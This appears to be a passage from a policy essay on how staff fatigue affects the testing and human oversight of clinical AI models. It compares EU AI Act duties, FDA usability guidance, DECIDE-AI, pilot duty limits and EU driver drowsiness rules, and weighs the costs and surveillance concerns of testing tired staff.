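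Omissions by tired staff are harder to account for than database faults. First, a database can record that a link failed, but a nurse who forgets to ask about chills leaves no record of the omission, so the hospital would have to get its omission rates from something like the crossed test. Second, the simulated faults removed fields at random, while a hurried nurse may skip questions mainly for certain patients. Skipping them for patients who look well would do less harm than random omissions, but skipping them for patients who are confused and slow to answer could do more.

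Many teams still rely on changes in inputs or outputs as a warning sign. Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi (2022), in *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring*, interviewed 13 people who worked on monitoring deployed models. All of them considered data drift part of the job, and one described using a change in a model's predictions "as a proxy for model performance". It is reasonable to investigate such a change, but to measure harm, a hospital has to find the correct answers for at least a random sample of cases, which should include enough late-shift cases to analyse separately.

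### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for providers, who develop "high-risk" AI systems, and deployers, who use them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the original date as 2 August 2026.

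The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and "context of use". Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, but the article doesn't mention fatigue or workload. Awareness may not be enough, since a tired physician at five in the morning can know about automation bias and still accept a number after a glance.

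The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. Hospitals and other deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". They must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and ensure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative. This article also does not mention fatigue or workload. "Support" could include breaks and enough staff, but the article preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, so a hospital could argue that it is free to set its own shift patterns.

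Of the Act's duties, those in the European Commission's *Article 10* come closest to addressing operator state in a model's inputs. Data sets must take into account features of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" where the system will work, to the extent that its purpose requires. A regulator could argue that a developer fell short by testing only on daytime notes and then selling the model to a hospital that is open all night, but nothing in the wording obliges a developer to consider this.

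For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. This is a second safeguard like the one in the example above. The two people can work the same shift, so two officers at the end of the same night would satisfy the rule but provide less protection than their average error rates suggest.

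AESIA's non-binding guide recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately gives some wrong outputs to test whether reviewers catch them. This mode could help organisations account for fatigue in testing. Airports similarly add fake weapons to X-ray images, but AESIA restricts its mode to test environments because a planted error in live use might cause a real one. Reviewers in a test session may be fresher and more suspicious than usual, though an organisation could address this fairly easily by running the session in the last hour of a shift.

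The guide's other main recommendation could make fatigue worse. For high-risk systems, it usually recommends that a person validate every action, even when there are a great many. Testers in the experiment with coding agents refused fewer dangerous commands as the prompts mounted up, and the same could happen here.

### Medical devices and clinical studies

The US FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) recommends that manufacturers test whether the intended users can operate a device without serious errors, under conditions "sufficiently realistic to represent actual conditions of use". The user characteristics it lists include stamina and "mental and emotional state", though not fatigue by name. The conditions to consider include poor light, noise, distractions and multitasking. Manufacturers can study workload by observing people as they work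 with similar devices.

The guidance also warns about preliminary tests in which the participants were "unrealistically well trained, capable, or careful". That description fits a study in which rested volunteers supply a model's inputs. The guidance does account for forgetting, one way in which people get worse with time, by recommending a gap of about an hour to a day or more between training and testing.

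The FDA suggests testing a device with at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. Its guidance defines groups as distinct when their characteristics, such as age or profession, would probably affect how they use the device. By the same logic, a manufacturer could treat people at the end of a night shift as a separate group. If 4% of rested users and 12% of tired users make some dangerous error, the chance of observing it at least once is 46% in a test with 15 rested people and 85% in a test with 15 tired people. Fifteen people would be enough to discover many problems, but far too few to measure how much more often tired people have them.

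These recommendations aren't binding, and they concern how people use a device, not how accurate a model is. The FDA revised the guidance in August 2026. According to Research Collective, a human-factors consultancy, the revision updated definitions and documentation advice but kept the central framework. In May, the FDA (2026) announced separate guidance on the human-factors information manufacturers should include when they apply to market a device.

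DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline for early, small-scale studies of AI in live clinical use. The Publication Plan's *DECIDE-AI* (2022) describes its 27 recommended items, 17 of them specific to AI, which cover topics such as users' characteristics, their familiarity with the system, and how they and the system interacted. Researchers could report shift length or workload under these headings, but neither is among the topics in the summary. A reporting guideline also covers only what researchers report, so a study could follow it fully without testing anyone after six in the evening.

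### Rules for pilots and drivers

Transport law deals with fatigue directly. American rules for passenger airlines limit a flight crew's duty period to between 9 and 14 hours when there are no relief pilots, depending on when it starts and how many flights it includes. The shortest limits apply to duties that start in the middle of the night. Before duty, pilots must have ten hours' rest that allows for eight hours' uninterrupted sleep, and must declare themselves fit to fly. An airline can depart from the limits if it runs an approved fatigue programme that is at least as safe.

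Aviation regulators limit pilots' hours because they have decided that the risk is too high after a certain number of hours. An airline doesn't have to show that its pilots make more errors after that many hours. Hours are much easier to check than accuracy, but limiting them prevents only the most extreme fatigue. A pilot who started at seven in the evening could legally still be on duty at five the next morning, when the nurse in the example writes her one-line note.

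The EU takes a different approach with drivers. Since July 2024, it has required new cars, vans, lorries and buses to have a system that assesses the driver's alertness from how the vehicle is driven and warns the driver if necessary. The system must respond at level 8 on a nine-point sleepiness scale, when a person is sleepy and making some effort to stay awake. Manufacturers must test it with human drivers, but the tests usually rely on the drivers' own ratings of their sleepiness rather than on how badly they drive, which is also a weakness of the smartwatch model of hospital fatigue.

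| Rule | Fatigue | Workload | Conditions of use | What must be shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "Context of use" | That competent, supported people can oversee the system effectively |
| FDA guidance (not binding) | Stamina and mental state | As a subject for preliminary research | Light, noise, distractions | That intended users avoid serious errors in realistic tests |
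| DECIDE-AI (not binding) | Not among the listed topics | Not among the listed topics | Place in the clinical care pathway | Nothing beyond a full report of the study |
| US flight-crew limits | Yes | Number of flights | Time of day when duty starts | That hours and rest are within limits, or that a fatigue programme is as safe |
| EU drowsiness warnings | Yes, as sleepiness | No | Driving on the road | That the system warns sleepy drivers |

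The transport rules treat fatigue as a hazard but don't require evidence of how it affects the work. The AI and device rules do require evidence about the work, but none of them mentions fatigue. A modest addition to the AI rules would require providers to state which hours and shift lengths their test data cover, and to report accuracy separately for late-shift inputs if the system will receive them. A hospital could then see whether a model had been tested on notes written in the tenth hour of a night shift.

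### The case against extra requirements

Testing tired people costs money. In the crossed test above, adding 360 patients with nothing serious to the 360 infected ones would mean 720 notes, which would take nurses 120 hours at ten minutes each. Having two rested and two tired physicians spend a minute reviewing each estimate would take another 48 hours. A large manufacturer could easily afford to do this once. Requiring it at every hospital after every model update would be much harder to afford, and the night sessions would take staff away from patient care.

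Regulators have accepted this sort of argument before. The US Federal Aviation Administration left cargo-only airlines out of its current pilot duty limits because it estimated that including them would cost much more than it was worth. Cargo pilots get just as tired as other pilots, but their planes carry fewer people.

The effects of fatigue may also be too small to justify special tests. In absolute terms, errors rose only slightly among radiology residents at the end of the night and among airport screeners on night shifts. Small effects also take large samples to rule out. If tiredness raised a model's miss rate from 4% to 6%, detecting the change would take about 1,900 infected patients in each operator state, ten times as many as a rise to 12% would require. Developers could not satisfy a rule that required them to prove that fatigue made no difference.

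This is a good argument against a universal requirement, but a weaker one against looking for large effects. Splitting existing results by hour and shift length takes very little work once someone has logged both. An organisation could reserve the crossed test for systems where that first analysis shows a clear decline, or where a single miss could kill someone. It should also consider whether the money would do more good spent on an extra nurse. A hospital that already knows its night staff are exhausted doesn't need a study of an AI model to justify hiring.

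The objection about surveillance is harder to answer. A log of time per case also records how fast each person works. Article 26 requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but not to get their agreement. The Act's restrictions on emotion recognition at work offer little protection either, because under its preamble emotion recognition doesn't include detecting physical states such as fatigue, for example in professional pilots and drivers.

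Under EU law, a driver warning system may not keep more data than it needs for its purpose, must delete data immediately after processing and may not pass any to third parties. An evaluation can't delete its data immediately because it has to compare cases over months. But it needs only group results, so people who don't manage the staff can analyse the log and delete the codes that link cases to individuals once the analysis is finished.

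Removing names won't protect everyone, because in a small clinic "tenth hour of the night shift" may describe only one nurse. Small clinics would have to pool their results with those of other clinics before reporting them by shift length. They need to do this anyway, because one nurse's notes are too few to show whether fatigue affects the model.
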